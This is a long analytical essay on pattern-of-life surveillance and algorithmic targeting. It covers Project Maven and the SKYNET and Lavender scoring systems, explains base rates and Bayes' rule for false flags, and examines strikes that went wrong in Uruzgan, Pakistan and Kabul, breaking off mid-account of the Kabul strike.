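The next step is to record what people appeared to be doing. When a man bends down beside a road, someone might enter "digging", "clearing a ditch" or "planting a bomb". The words are easier to search and pass on than the video, and a commander who reads them later may never see the video. The Intercept described "baseball cards", on which the American military summarised a person's data, relationships and pattern of life. If such a card lists three visits to a compound but omits that the drone lost the man for an hour before one of them, its reader cannot know that this visit is in doubt.

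A wrong label on a place does more damage than one on a person because it affects everyone who goes there. In Airwars' story, software flags unmarked trucks at a disused community centre as unusual activity. The army then tracks the phones of everyone who enters, with dozens of visits a day. One visitor sends a text whose automatic translation contains the words "launching soon", which triggers an emergency protocol. The phrase could refer to a shop or a website as well as a rocket, but the analyst does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable.

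Labels can also support each other without any new evidence. An analyst may consider a house suspicious because a suspected man goes there, and then consider the man more suspicious because he goes to a suspicious house. A program that computes a score from the record could count the same suspicion twice. Labels can also remain in the record after the facts change, as one did in the American target file on the Minab school.

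### What is normal here

Finally, analysts compare what they have recorded with a baseline, a description of how a person or community usually behaves. The baseline may come from the person's own past. Sculley and colleagues illustrate this with an invented fishing vessel that spends each of a hundred days at one of three locations. It is at location 1 on 32 days that have a recorded next day, and after nine of those days it moves to location 2. The estimated chance of that move is therefore 9 ÷ 32, or 28%.

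This first model uses only the vessel's location today. A second also uses its location the previous day, which should capture longer habits. If the vessel has just moved from location 1 to location 2, the second model gives a 22% chance that it will go to location 3 next. But the vessel had moved from location 1 to location 2 only nine times, and it went on to location 3 on two of those occasions. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that models with longer memories need more data, and someone with a fortnight of video has much less than they did.

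The hundred positions were generated at random, but the second model gives the vessel a 67% chance of staying at location 2 after two days there. Someone who did not know where the data came from could easily take this for a habit. People look for routines in records like these because they expect to find them, and short records contain many that occur by chance.

A prediction also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which the counts cannot show. Sculley and colleagues point out that a vessel may behave quite differently at weekends, and suggest modelling weekdays and weekends separately. Village routines also change with market days, harvests, funerals, religious holidays and the weeks when farmers clear their channels. Two weeks of watching will more often than not miss something that a family does once a month, so when it does happen it will look like a departure from routine.

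Analysts also need a baseline for the community, because behaviour that is unusual for one person may be normal for the place. Digging beside a road at dawn is unremarkable in a valley where everyone does it in March. A gathering of armed men is less suspicious where councils of elders meet in the open, as at Datta Khel, than where they do not. An observer who uses the baseline of another district, or of his own country, will misjudge what is unusual. Airwars similarly warns that software that searches for anomalies may struggle to tell a threat from ordinary variation. In war, families load cars at night to flee, drivers avoid main roads and people switch off their phones, so a baseline from before the fighting makes frightened civilians look suspicious.

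### The surveillance of Khamenei's guards

Israel spent years learning what was normal in Tehran. The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), which carries the Financial Times account in full, adds detail to the story of the parked cars. Nearly all the cameras in the city had been hacked, and their encrypted footage went to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. The files on the guards also covered their routes to work. Each guard was normally assigned to a particular official, so the arrival of a guard's car was evidence that the official was in the building.

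Khamenei's identity and position were known without the cameras. His pattern of life, and his guards', helped to predict where he would be and when. Errors in the method therefore matter much less here than they would in a signature strike. Confusing two guards in the footage might have produced a wrong prediction of where he would be on a Saturday morning, but it could not have led to an unknown man being identified as the supreme leader.

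The planners did not rely on routine alone. The cameras were one of hundreds of streams of intelligence, and on the day, cameras and hacked phone networks indicated that the meeting was on schedule and senior officials were on their way. The CIA's human source gave more concrete information. One person told the Financial Times that in wartime it was unusual for Khamenei to be outside his two bunkers, which Israeli bombs could not have reached. His wartime routine therefore suggested that he would not be in an office above ground, and the attackers had to know that he was breaking it. Berman relays a New York Times report that the two countries had meant to start the war on Friday night and waited until morning for this reason.

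Israeli doctrine also requires two senior officers to independently confirm, with high certainty, that a target is at the location and who is with him. This check comes after years of surveillance and directly tests the prediction against the current situation.

According to the same article, Israel applied social network analysis, the mathematical study of who is connected to whom, to billions of data points to find unexpected centres of decision-making and new people to watch and kill. The article says algorithms have also automated the tracking of individual targets, which used to require people to confirm sightings visually and weed out false ones. It gives no figures for how often the automated tracking follows the wrong person. Iran hacked cameras in Jerusalem during the 2025 war and, according to Israeli prosecutors, bribed Israelis to map a prominent politician's jogging route.

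### Project Maven

Project Maven, the American military's best-known attempt to automate these steps, began in 2017. At the time, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, according to Stanley's (2026) testimony to a House subcommittee, *Written Statement for the Record*. Maven's software was meant to search the video and alert them to anything of interest. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

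Its founding director, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, had already helped to bring Palantir's software to American forces in Afghanistan in 2011. According to Lawfare, the software combined data from different sources and showed that those forces had raided one location at least twenty times.

Forces now use the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that puts data from many sources on one map. CSIS treats Project Maven as a continuing programme and the Smart System as one of its outputs, while DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) calls the original project defunct. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. These can include drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals, documents, and the positions and supplies of friendly forces. Stanley told Congress that his teams had since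 added new signals intelligence and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours.

Most of what the system is publicly known to automate comes at the start and end of the process. At the start, software marks possible targets in live video with a yellow box and can count vehicles or people. A human analyst checks the label. At the end, the user turns the object into a target with a few clicks, and the system ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, can order the strike on the same screen and then watches the result.

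Language models have added something closer to pattern-of-life analysis. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. CSIS reports that the model in use was Anthropic's Claude, and that the Pentagon ordered contractors to remove it in 2026 after the company refused to drop limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

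In the process CSIS describes, a person checks the labels on objects. An analyst can confirm in a second or two that a box contains a truck. Confirming that forty boxes from six days contain the same truck, or that its journeys are unusual for the district, takes much longer and needs different evidence. The pattern could therefore be false even if a person had correctly approved every label.

By March 2026 every American combatant command was using the Maven Smart System (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). That month Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, with its own stable funding in the budget, by the end of September. An official said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). Officials also said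 the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps began to offer accounts to authorised personnel at every level (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

The office that supports the system became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Experts have since urged the Pentagon to tell the public more about it (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

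Officials credit Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or roughly one every four minutes. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but the evidence CSIS gives is mostly about speed and staffing. In one series of exercises, about twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than two thousand people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. There is less public evidence on accuracy. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no sign that early use in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

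Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines from days to seconds. It takes weeks or months to build a baseline of normal life or to gather evidence that someone regularly fights for a group. If people make a decision based on this information in seconds, they are relying on records compiled earlier and have very little time to check whether those records are still right.

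## How a record becomes a score, and why most flags can be wrong

Nobody can read the records of several million people, so armed forces that search a whole population for fighters use software that reduces each record to a number and flags everyone whose number is high enough. Two such systems have become public in some detail. The American National Security Agency (NSA) tested SKYNET on Pakistani phone records around 2012. Six Israeli intelligence officers said their army used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza for attack after October 2023. The army disputes their account.

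### From months of calls to one number

The software first turns the record into a list of measurements, called features. For a phone, these might include the number of masts it used in a month, the share of its calls that were incoming, and the number of nights it spent away from its usual mast. A month of someone's phone records becomes one row in a table, with a column for each feature. The row leaves out anything the features don't measure, such as the reason for a journey.

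SKYNET used about eighty features, according to the classified slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). Another presentation among The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents lists some of the behaviour that interested the NSA, including regularly visiting certain places, frequently changing SIM cards or handsets, often switching a phone off, and using a phone little and only to receive calls.

Engineers then give the software the records of people whom the agency already believes to be fighters or couriers, along with records of other people, and it searches for combinations of features that separate the two groups. SKYNET's most successful method was a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. A decision tree classifies a phone through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it used more than forty masts in a month and whether it was ever off for a whole day. Each tree is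 built from a random part of the data, and a phone's score is the percentage of trees that class it as a courier's.

Officers interviewed for *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, said the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. Human Rights Watch (2024) drew technical details from a lecture by an officer of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence branch, who described a method called positive-unlabelled learning. The engineers have a short list of people they believe to be militants and a very long list of people about whom they know nothing. The software finds what the people on the short list have in common and ranks everyone else by resemblance to them.

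A rating measures how closely a person resembles known militants, so a rating of 80 need not mean that 80 out of 100 people with that rating are militants. To convert ratings into probabilities, the engineers would have to know how common militants are in the whole population. They cannot get that figure from a list of known militants, because it contains only the people the intelligence service happened to catch or notice.

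Finally, someone chooses a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores above it. With a lower threshold, it finds more fighters but also flags more people who are not fighters. The right threshold can't be calculated until someone decides how many wrong flags are acceptable. Human Rights Watch found that officers reportedly made that decision for Lavender.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

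In a hypothetical region with 1,000,000 adults, 1,000 are fighters. The base rate, meaning the share of the population who are targets before considering evidence about any individual, is 1 in 1,000. A test catches 80% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

The test flags 800 fighters. It also wrongly flags as targets 1% of the 999,000 people who are not fighters, which is 9,990 false positives. Only 800 of the 10,790 flags, or 7.4%, are correct.

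This test classifies about 99% of the population correctly, but nearly all of those correct results are for people it correctly did not flag. An officer looking at a flag needs to know what share of flags are correct, and that share is much lower than 99%.

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the same result in one line when written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

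The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the person is a fighter than if not. For this test it is 80% ÷ 1%, or 80. Before the test, the odds that a given adult is a fighter are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by 80, to 80 to 999, so the probability that a flagged adult is a fighter is 80 ÷ (80 + 999), or 7.4%.

The flag is strong evidence, raising the chance that someone is a fighter from one in a thousand to roughly one in thirteen. That is a good reason to look more closely at him, but far too weak a reason to kill him. The chance is still low because fighters were so rare, and it would change greatly with a different base rate even if the test stayed the same.

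| Fighters in the population | Odds before the flag | Odds after the flag | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 80 to 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 80 to 999 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 80 to 99 | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 80 to 9 | 90% |

A unit that tried the test in a camp where one adult in ten was a fighter would find that nine in ten of the people it flagged were fighters. If the unit then used the same test in a city where fighters were much rarer, it could be wrong about nine in ten of the people it flagged.

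An agency can therefore improve its results by first narrowing the population it classifies. George Danezis, a computer scientist at University College London, made this point in Grothoff and Porup (2016), *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. He said that if analysts apply a classifier only to people within two steps of known suspects in a network of contacts, they start from a higher base rate and will kill fewer innocent people.

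But the people near known suspects include their brothers, neighbours and customers, whose calls and journeys resemble a fighter's more than a stranger's would. The test may wrongly flag 10% of them instead of 1%. Its likelihood ratio is then 8, so even if one in ten of the people tested is a fighter, only 47% of the flags are right.

Lowering the threshold also adds people who are much less likely to be fighters than the average for the whole list suggests. Suppose officers in the region of a million adults lower it until the test catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. The list now has 900 right flags and 29,970 wrong ones, so 2.9% are right. The change added 100 fighters and 19,980 other people, so about one in two hundred of the newly flagged is a fighter.

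### What longer observation adds

Evidence from another source can greatly increase the share of flagged people who are fighters. Suppose the first test used phone records, and analysts then apply an equally strong, fully independent test, based on informants' reports, to the 10,790 people it flagged. The second test flags 640 of the 800 fighters and about 100 of the 9,990 others, so about 86% of people with two flags are fighters. Each flag multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter by 80, so two flags raise the odds from 1:999 to 6,400:999. Together, though, the two tests miss 360 of the 1,000 fighters.

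Independence here requires that, among people who are not fighters, a wrong flag from the phone test does not make a wrong flag from the informants more likely, and that the same holds for correct flags among fighters. If the informants got their suspicions from a soldier who had seen the phone list, they would name the same people. Their likelihood ratio for anyone the phone test had already flagged would be 1, so the list would still contain 800 fighters and 9,990 others, and 7.4% of its flags would be right.

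Watching the same habit for longer usually adds little new evidence. Suppose a system flags a man because he often drives to a village where fighters live. If he is not a fighter, he has some other reason to go. He may be a taxi driver, or his mother may live there, and next week he will drive there again for the same reason.

Suppose that each week after the first, the test again flags 95% of the fighters still on the list and 90% of the others. After ten weeks the list has about 504 fighters and 3,870 other people, so fighters make up 11.5% of it, up from 7.4% after the first week. Adding one independent indicator instead raised that share to 86%.

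An analyst who treats repeated behaviour as independent evidence can become far too confident that a man is a fighter. Suppose fighters are twice as likely as other men to be regulars at a particular tea house, and all regulars go every day. A drone films a man there on fourteen days in a row. If the analyst counts each visit as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, he doubles the odds fourteen times, multiplying them by 16,384. Starting odds of 1 to 999 become about 16 to 1, a 94% chance that the man is a fighter. But the fourteen visits together show only that he is a regular, so the odds should be doubled once, which gives a 0.2% chance.

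The repeated visits rule out a single chance visit. But they cannot correct a wrong idea of what the visits mean, because each one is misread in the same way, just as the shovel was labelled as a rifle in all ten sightings.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much correlated readings are worth. If every pair of n readings has the same correlation r, their average is worth only n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent readings. With a correlation of 0.9 between any two days, fourteen days of surveillance are worth about 1.1 independent days, and so are sixty. However long the surveillance lasts, the total can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11.

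Evidence that looks varied may have a single cause. In a fictional case from Airwars, about 20% of Christo's Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, he has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have seen him near its base. These could be four separate reasons for suspicion, or they could all be explained by his having grown up in a garrison town and gone to school with people who later enlisted. A well-trained model can learn that these signs tend to occur together and avoid counting them four times, but it needs many examples of soldiers' friends and brothers who did not enlist.

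Likelihood ratios also change with circumstances. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, suggested that changing phones every few months and moving house often could raise a person's rating. If 30% of militants and 3% of other people change phones within a few months in peacetime, the likelihood ratio is 10. Once the bombing starts, people lose phones, lend them to relatives and flee from one address to the next. If 60% of militants and 50% of everyone else now change phones, the ratio falls to 1.2. A model trained before the war would still treat the habit as strong evidence.

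### SKYNET

The SKYNET slides, dated June 2012, describe a search for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. NSA analysts wanted to find phones whose owners behaved like known couriers, without tracing calls from the known couriers' phones. They searched about 55 million phones that had been active in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

The software trained on six couriers' phones and was tested on whether it could pick out a seventh, with each of the seven phones held out in turn. The comparison group was 100,000 phones chosen at random, all assumed not to belong to couriers. When the threshold was set so that the software missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. With more training examples, that rate fell to 0.008%.

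Of 55 million phones, 0.18% is 99,000 and 0.008% is 4,400. Grothoff and Porup put the lower figure at 15,000 because they applied the rate to Pakistan's whole population, which is larger than the group the NSA analysed. The number of couriers is unknown. If there were as many as 1,000, the software would find 500, and they would make up 0.5% of the flagged phones at the higher rate and about 10% at the lower one.

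Patrick Ball, a statistician who has testified before war crimes tribunals, told Grothoff and Porup that the evaluation would be worthless if the NSA had tested its model on the records used to train it. The slides describe leaving each courier's phone out of the training data before testing on it, so this objection doesn't seem to apply to the original seven. Ball's other objection, that there were far too few known cases, is more damaging. With seven phones, finding or missing one more changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points, and the 0.008% false alarm rate amounts to eight of the 100,000 random phones.

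Grothoff and Porup also argue that the comparison was unfair. The couriers belonged to one cluster of linked people, while 100,000 phones drawn at random from 55 million mostly have no links to each other. Software can tell a connected group from unconnected strangers without having learned anything about couriers. A fairer test would have included clusters of innocent people, such as the staff of a haulage firm.

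To get the extra training examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the phone numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. They then used these phones to teach the software which travel patterns mark a courier. The lower error rate may therefore partly reflect the analysts' own idea of how couriers travel. Ball added that a model like this will completely miss terrorists who differ from those in the training set.

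Still, 21 of the software's 500 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance, while a random pick of 500 active Pakistani phones would include 0.64 on average. The analysts concluded that they were on the right track. That is reasonable if the goal is to find phones to monitor, but the slides offer no such confirmation for the other 479.

One high scorer was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Grothoff and Porup describe him as the top-rated target overall, but the slide shows only that he scored highest among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and notes that he worked for Al Jazeera. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, he has denied being a member. He travelled to interview insurgents for his job, so his phone's movements resembled a courier's.

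The result was arguably a success for surveillance, since Zaidan did meet the people the NSA wanted to find, but it would have been a disastrous basis for an attack. More weeks of phone records could not have corrected the mistake, because he would have kept meeting those people for his job.

No strike has been publicly tied to SKYNET's output. Grothoff and Porup acknowledge that what happened to people after the software labelled them is unknown, though their title suggests a link to strikes. An intelligence agency also has good reason to follow a courier instead of killing him, since he may lead it to someone more important. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations, but his remark covers much more than this program.

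Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* argues that the score alone probably never selected a target and was more likely one source among several. If so, it argues, the law has no reason to treat the score differently from an informant's tip, which can also be wrong. The important question is how much weight the people in charge give it. A tip about a man's contacts may gradually replace evidence of what he has done, and Heller found a list of associates inadequate.

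The courts have not settled the matter. Bilal Abdul Kareem, a journalist from New York, sued the US government because he believed he was on its kill list. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, and a judge dismissed the case.

### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

Before October 2023, according to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army used the term "human target" for senior commanders only. An intelligence officer checked the evidence of each commander's rank and found out where he lived and when he was at home. After Hamas's attack on 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target. The list grew from a few dozen to tens of thousands, far too many for officers to investigate one by one. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

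About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged 90% of the selections correct, and the army then approved Lavender for general use.

This 90% is the share of flags that were right, so unlike SKYNET's 0.18%, it already takes the base rate into account. The equivalent figure in the region of a million adults was 7.4%. Even taken at face value, the 90% means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. The sample was large enough, since with 300 people the margin of error would be about three or four percentage points.

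The checkers' standard for a correct rating is harder to judge. According to Abraham, they tested whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, which also runs ministries and a police force, but a senior officer he calls B. took the figure to mean membership of the military wing. Public accounts do not describe the evidence the checkers used. If they relied on the same intercepted calls and contacts that had produced the rating, they would often have repeated the software's mistakes.

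The figure would also require a very good test. One of Abraham's sources, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, worked from an estimate of 40,000 militants. Gaza had about 2.3 million people. For 33,300 of 37,000 flags to be right, Lavender would have had to be roughly 500 times more likely to flag a militant than anyone else. If only grown men are counted, perhaps a quarter of the population, the ratio is still about 120. Israel has watched Gaza closely for decades and may have managed this, but the checkers may also have been too lenient in judging the flags.

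The 90% accuracy figure and the total of 37,000 people marked may come from different thresholds. B. said that the number marked changed constantly, depending on the threshold officers set. According to B., officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran out of targets, and when they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark civil defence workers and police officers. Accuracy in a sample taken at one threshold is a poor guide to accuracy among people added at a lower one. If the peak of 37,000 came from a lower threshold than the sample, more than 3,700 of them were probably wrongly marked.

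Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, told Abraham that the training examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, such as civil defence workers. This would have trained the software to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of a militant. The sources said Lavender also mistakenly flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

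Officers did not have to look at the intelligence behind a flag on a supposed junior militant. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each one, checking only that the voice on the phone was a man's. The reasoning was that the armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant a mistake. If men and women were wrongly flagged equally often, this check would remove half of the wrong flags. For the region of a million adults, that would raise the share of correct flags from 7.4% to about 14%. But B. said the most common mistake was that a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, who would pass the check.

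B. defended the system, saying that he trusted a statistical process more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". The comparison is fair in principle, since investigators also make mistakes and nobody has published an error rate for the old procedure. But other officers can overrule a tired or angry colleague, and they had no such chance with a flag that they were told to treat as an order.

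Other software then located the people on the list. One program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when they entered their family homes, where the army usually bombed them at night. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army used a tool with this function. The organisation considers phone location too inaccurate for the purpose, for reasons that also apply to the phone tracking used in American drone strikes. Errors in location add to errors in the list. If 90% of the flags were right and, independently, 90% of the alerts were right about who was at home, only 81% of the strikes would find a militant. Abraham reports cases in which the intended target was not in the house.

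The number of people tracked depended on more than evidence. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Two sources said that during the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. A wrong flag could therefore lead to the deaths of a whole family in a house with no militant in it.

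### The Israeli army's denial

The Israeli army rejects this account. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that it has no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its rules require an analyst to check independently that each target is lawful and to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

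The claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture. In February 2023, eight months before the war, the officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. The lecture does not settle the more important dispute over whether analysts checked each flag during the war. The officer stressed that people made the final decisions, and officers in the target rooms may not have followed the army's rules.

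The Guardian also published the officers' claims, including the 90% figure, but Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared its accounts with the Guardian. Both reports rely on the same six officers, so they count as roughly one observation. Six officers with first-hand experience are still substantial evidence, and their accounts agree on the main points. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. It judged that the army had used such tools more for speed than for accuracy.

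### New evidence in 2025 and 2026

Abraham later revealed an internal Israeli intelligence database that implied that 83% of the dead in Gaza were civilians. This figure cannot show how badly the targeting software worked, though it is sometimes used that way. If every flag was right and each strike killed one militant and five civilians in his household, 83% of the dead would be civilians. If one flag in ten was wrong, the share would be 85%. The share depends far more on how many people the army was willing to kill around each target than on the quality of the flags, and it also includes deaths from ground fighting and other kinds of strikes.

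In June 2026 the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper arguing that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, said the ratings combined satellite images, phone locations, payments, messages and family relationships. Rehak said this list came from the work of journalists, including Abraham. The paper analyses the legal and technical implications of what is already known about the system, and does not independently confirm the officers' accounts. *Naza*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that won a jury prize at Venice in September 2026, includes further testimony from soldiers.

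Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the software met a demand for volume, and that attention to the error rate misses this point. He also argues that approving each strike separately made mass bombing look like thousands of lawful decisions. By his account, the army had hit 1,500 targets two days into the war when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

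The arithmetic partly supports him. A more accurate test reduces the number of wrong flags only if the army does not use the improvement to justify flagging more people, and B.'s account of the moving threshold suggests that it did. But error rates still matter to the person flagged, and a commander who must presume that people are civilians in case of doubt needs to know how likely a flag is to be wrong.

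Much less has come out about American systems. The NSA did not answer SPYSCAPE's questions about whether it still uses SKYNET or a successor. Shabibi reported in November 2026 that the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by Project Maven's software remains classified. One publicly known strike took place in 2019, during the raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of Islamic State. The software detected a vehicle that the soldiers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The survivor, who lost an arm, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The Pentagon rejected his claim, then opened a second review and never released the results.

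## Strikes that went wrong after long observation

The American soldiers who destroyed the van at Barisha had known about it for only minutes. American forces have also made grave mistakes about people and places they had studied for much longer. Drone crews followed a convoy in Uruzgan for more than three hours and a car in Kabul for about eight. They watched a compound in Pakistan for hundreds of hours. The records on a building in Minab went back more than a decade. These mistakes had different causes, and more observation of the same kind would have corrected few of them.

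### The convoy in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American special forces landed near a village in Uruzgan province, in southern Afghanistan, to look for insurgents. The crew of a gunship overhead noticed vehicles that seemed to be signalling to each other with their headlights. A Predator drone then followed two SUVs and a pickup truck. Its crew worked from an air base in Nevada, and image analysts known as screeners watched the same video in Florida. The commander on the ground relied on what the crew told him by radio. In 2011, the Los Angeles Times published long extracts from the transcript of the crew's conversation in an article by David Cloud.

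The crew had some reason to be wary, because intercepted messages suggested that a Taliban commander nearby was gathering men for an attack. Shortly after six the travellers stopped, got out and prayed. The camera operator took this as confirmation: "This is definitely it, this is their force." But many Afghan men travelling at dawn would stop to pray, whether or not they were fighters. The prayer therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely have changed the crew's estimate of whether the travellers were fighters.

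Some of what the crew saw should have lowered the estimate. The screeners reported at least one child. One crew member doubted that children would be out at that hour, and another complained that the screeners were quick to call out children but not rifles. Later messages to the ground referred to the children as "adolescents", a word that also covers boys old enough to carry a gun. The convoy then turned away from the special forces, which the Americans interpreted as an attempt to outflank the soldiers. It was about twelve miles from them when helicopters attacked it at about a quarter to nine.

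The passengers were shopkeepers going to buy supplies, students returning to class, people who needed a doctor, and families visiting relatives. Many were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban have long persecuted. By the American count, the helicopters killed 15 or 16 men and wounded 12 people. Village elders counted 23 dead, including boys aged three and four. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they noticed women in bright clothing among the survivors.

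Major General Timothy McHale, who led the army's inquiry, found that the ground commander had not understood who was in the vehicles or where they were heading. He blamed much of this on the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting". The crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. McHale also criticised two command posts, whose staff could have analysed the evidence but did not warn the commander that the convoy might be harmless. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the war, reprimanded or admonished six officers.

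At Uruzgan, as at Datta Khel a year later, the video accurately showed what a group of men were doing, but the observers misunderstood it. Another three hours of video at Uruzgan would have shown more driving and perhaps another prayer. It would have helped much more to ask someone familiar with the district which people travel that road before dawn in February.

### The hostages in Pakistan

In January 2015 the CIA attacked a compound in the Shawal valley, on Pakistan's border with Afghanistan. President Obama said three months later that the decision was based on hundreds of hours of surveillance, and his spokesman added that the surveillance had been nearly continuous in the final days. The observers believed with near certainty, as the 2013 rules required, that al-Qaeda was using the compound and that no civilians were there.

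The CIA was right that the site was linked to al-Qaeda, though it had not known that Ahmed Farouq, an al-Qaeda leader, was there. It wrongly judged that no civilians were present, and the strike killed two hostages. Warren Weinstein was a 73-year-old American aid contractor whom gunmen had kidnapped in Lahore in 2011, and Giovanni Lo Porto was an Italian aid worker whom militants had seized the following year. According to press accounts, the drone operators who watched the burials saw six bodies when they had expected four.

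Nobody had observed the hostages, so the error was not a misreading of their behaviour. Al-Qaeda had good reason to keep them indoors, and officials later suspected that it had held them underground. Aerial surveillance can show that people are present, but it is much weaker evidence that they are absent, especially when they are people whom someone is trying to hide, such as hostages.

Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a civilian lives with the fighters in a compound. An ordinary resident, such as a fighter's wife, might step into view on one day in three. She would then go unseen for ten days only about 1.7% of the time, so ten days without a sighting would lower the chance that she lives there from 5% to about 0.1%. A prisoner locked in a cellar would never step into view, so the chance that he is there would stay at 5% however long the analysts watched. An analyst who applies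 the first calculation to everybody will be nearly certain that the compound contains no civilians, but will have no basis for ruling out hostages.

Obama took responsibility, apologised and announced a full review. He said an initial assessment found that the operation had followed the government's guidelines. If that is correct, the case counts against the guidelines themselves, because officials applied the near-certainty standard as written and still killed two men they did not know were there. The government did not publish the review. In 2016 it agreed to pay Lo Porto's family about €1.2 million, without accepting legal liability.

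To detect people who stay out of sight, observers need other sources, such as an informant, an intercepted conversation, or a count of meals carried indoors. Few of these were available in the Shawal valley. Planners can also include some uncertainty in the estimate of civilian harm for any building that al-Qaeda uses in a region where it holds hostages, even if the building looks quiet.

### The white Corolla in Kabul

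On 26 August 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State killed 13 of them and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. American commanders expected another attack and had reports that it would involve a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. On the morning of 29 August they saw one stop at a house they associated with the group. Several drones followed the car for about eight hours.

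The driver visited several buildings and picked up and dropped off other men. In the afternoon the men carefully loaded containers into the car, and the observers thought they held explosives. Shortly before five o'clock the car pulled into a courtyard a few kilometres from the airport. The commander ordered the strike because he thought he might lose his chance if the car drove back into traffic. Military officials reported a second explosion that seemed to confirm there had been a bomb, and General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called the strike "righteous".

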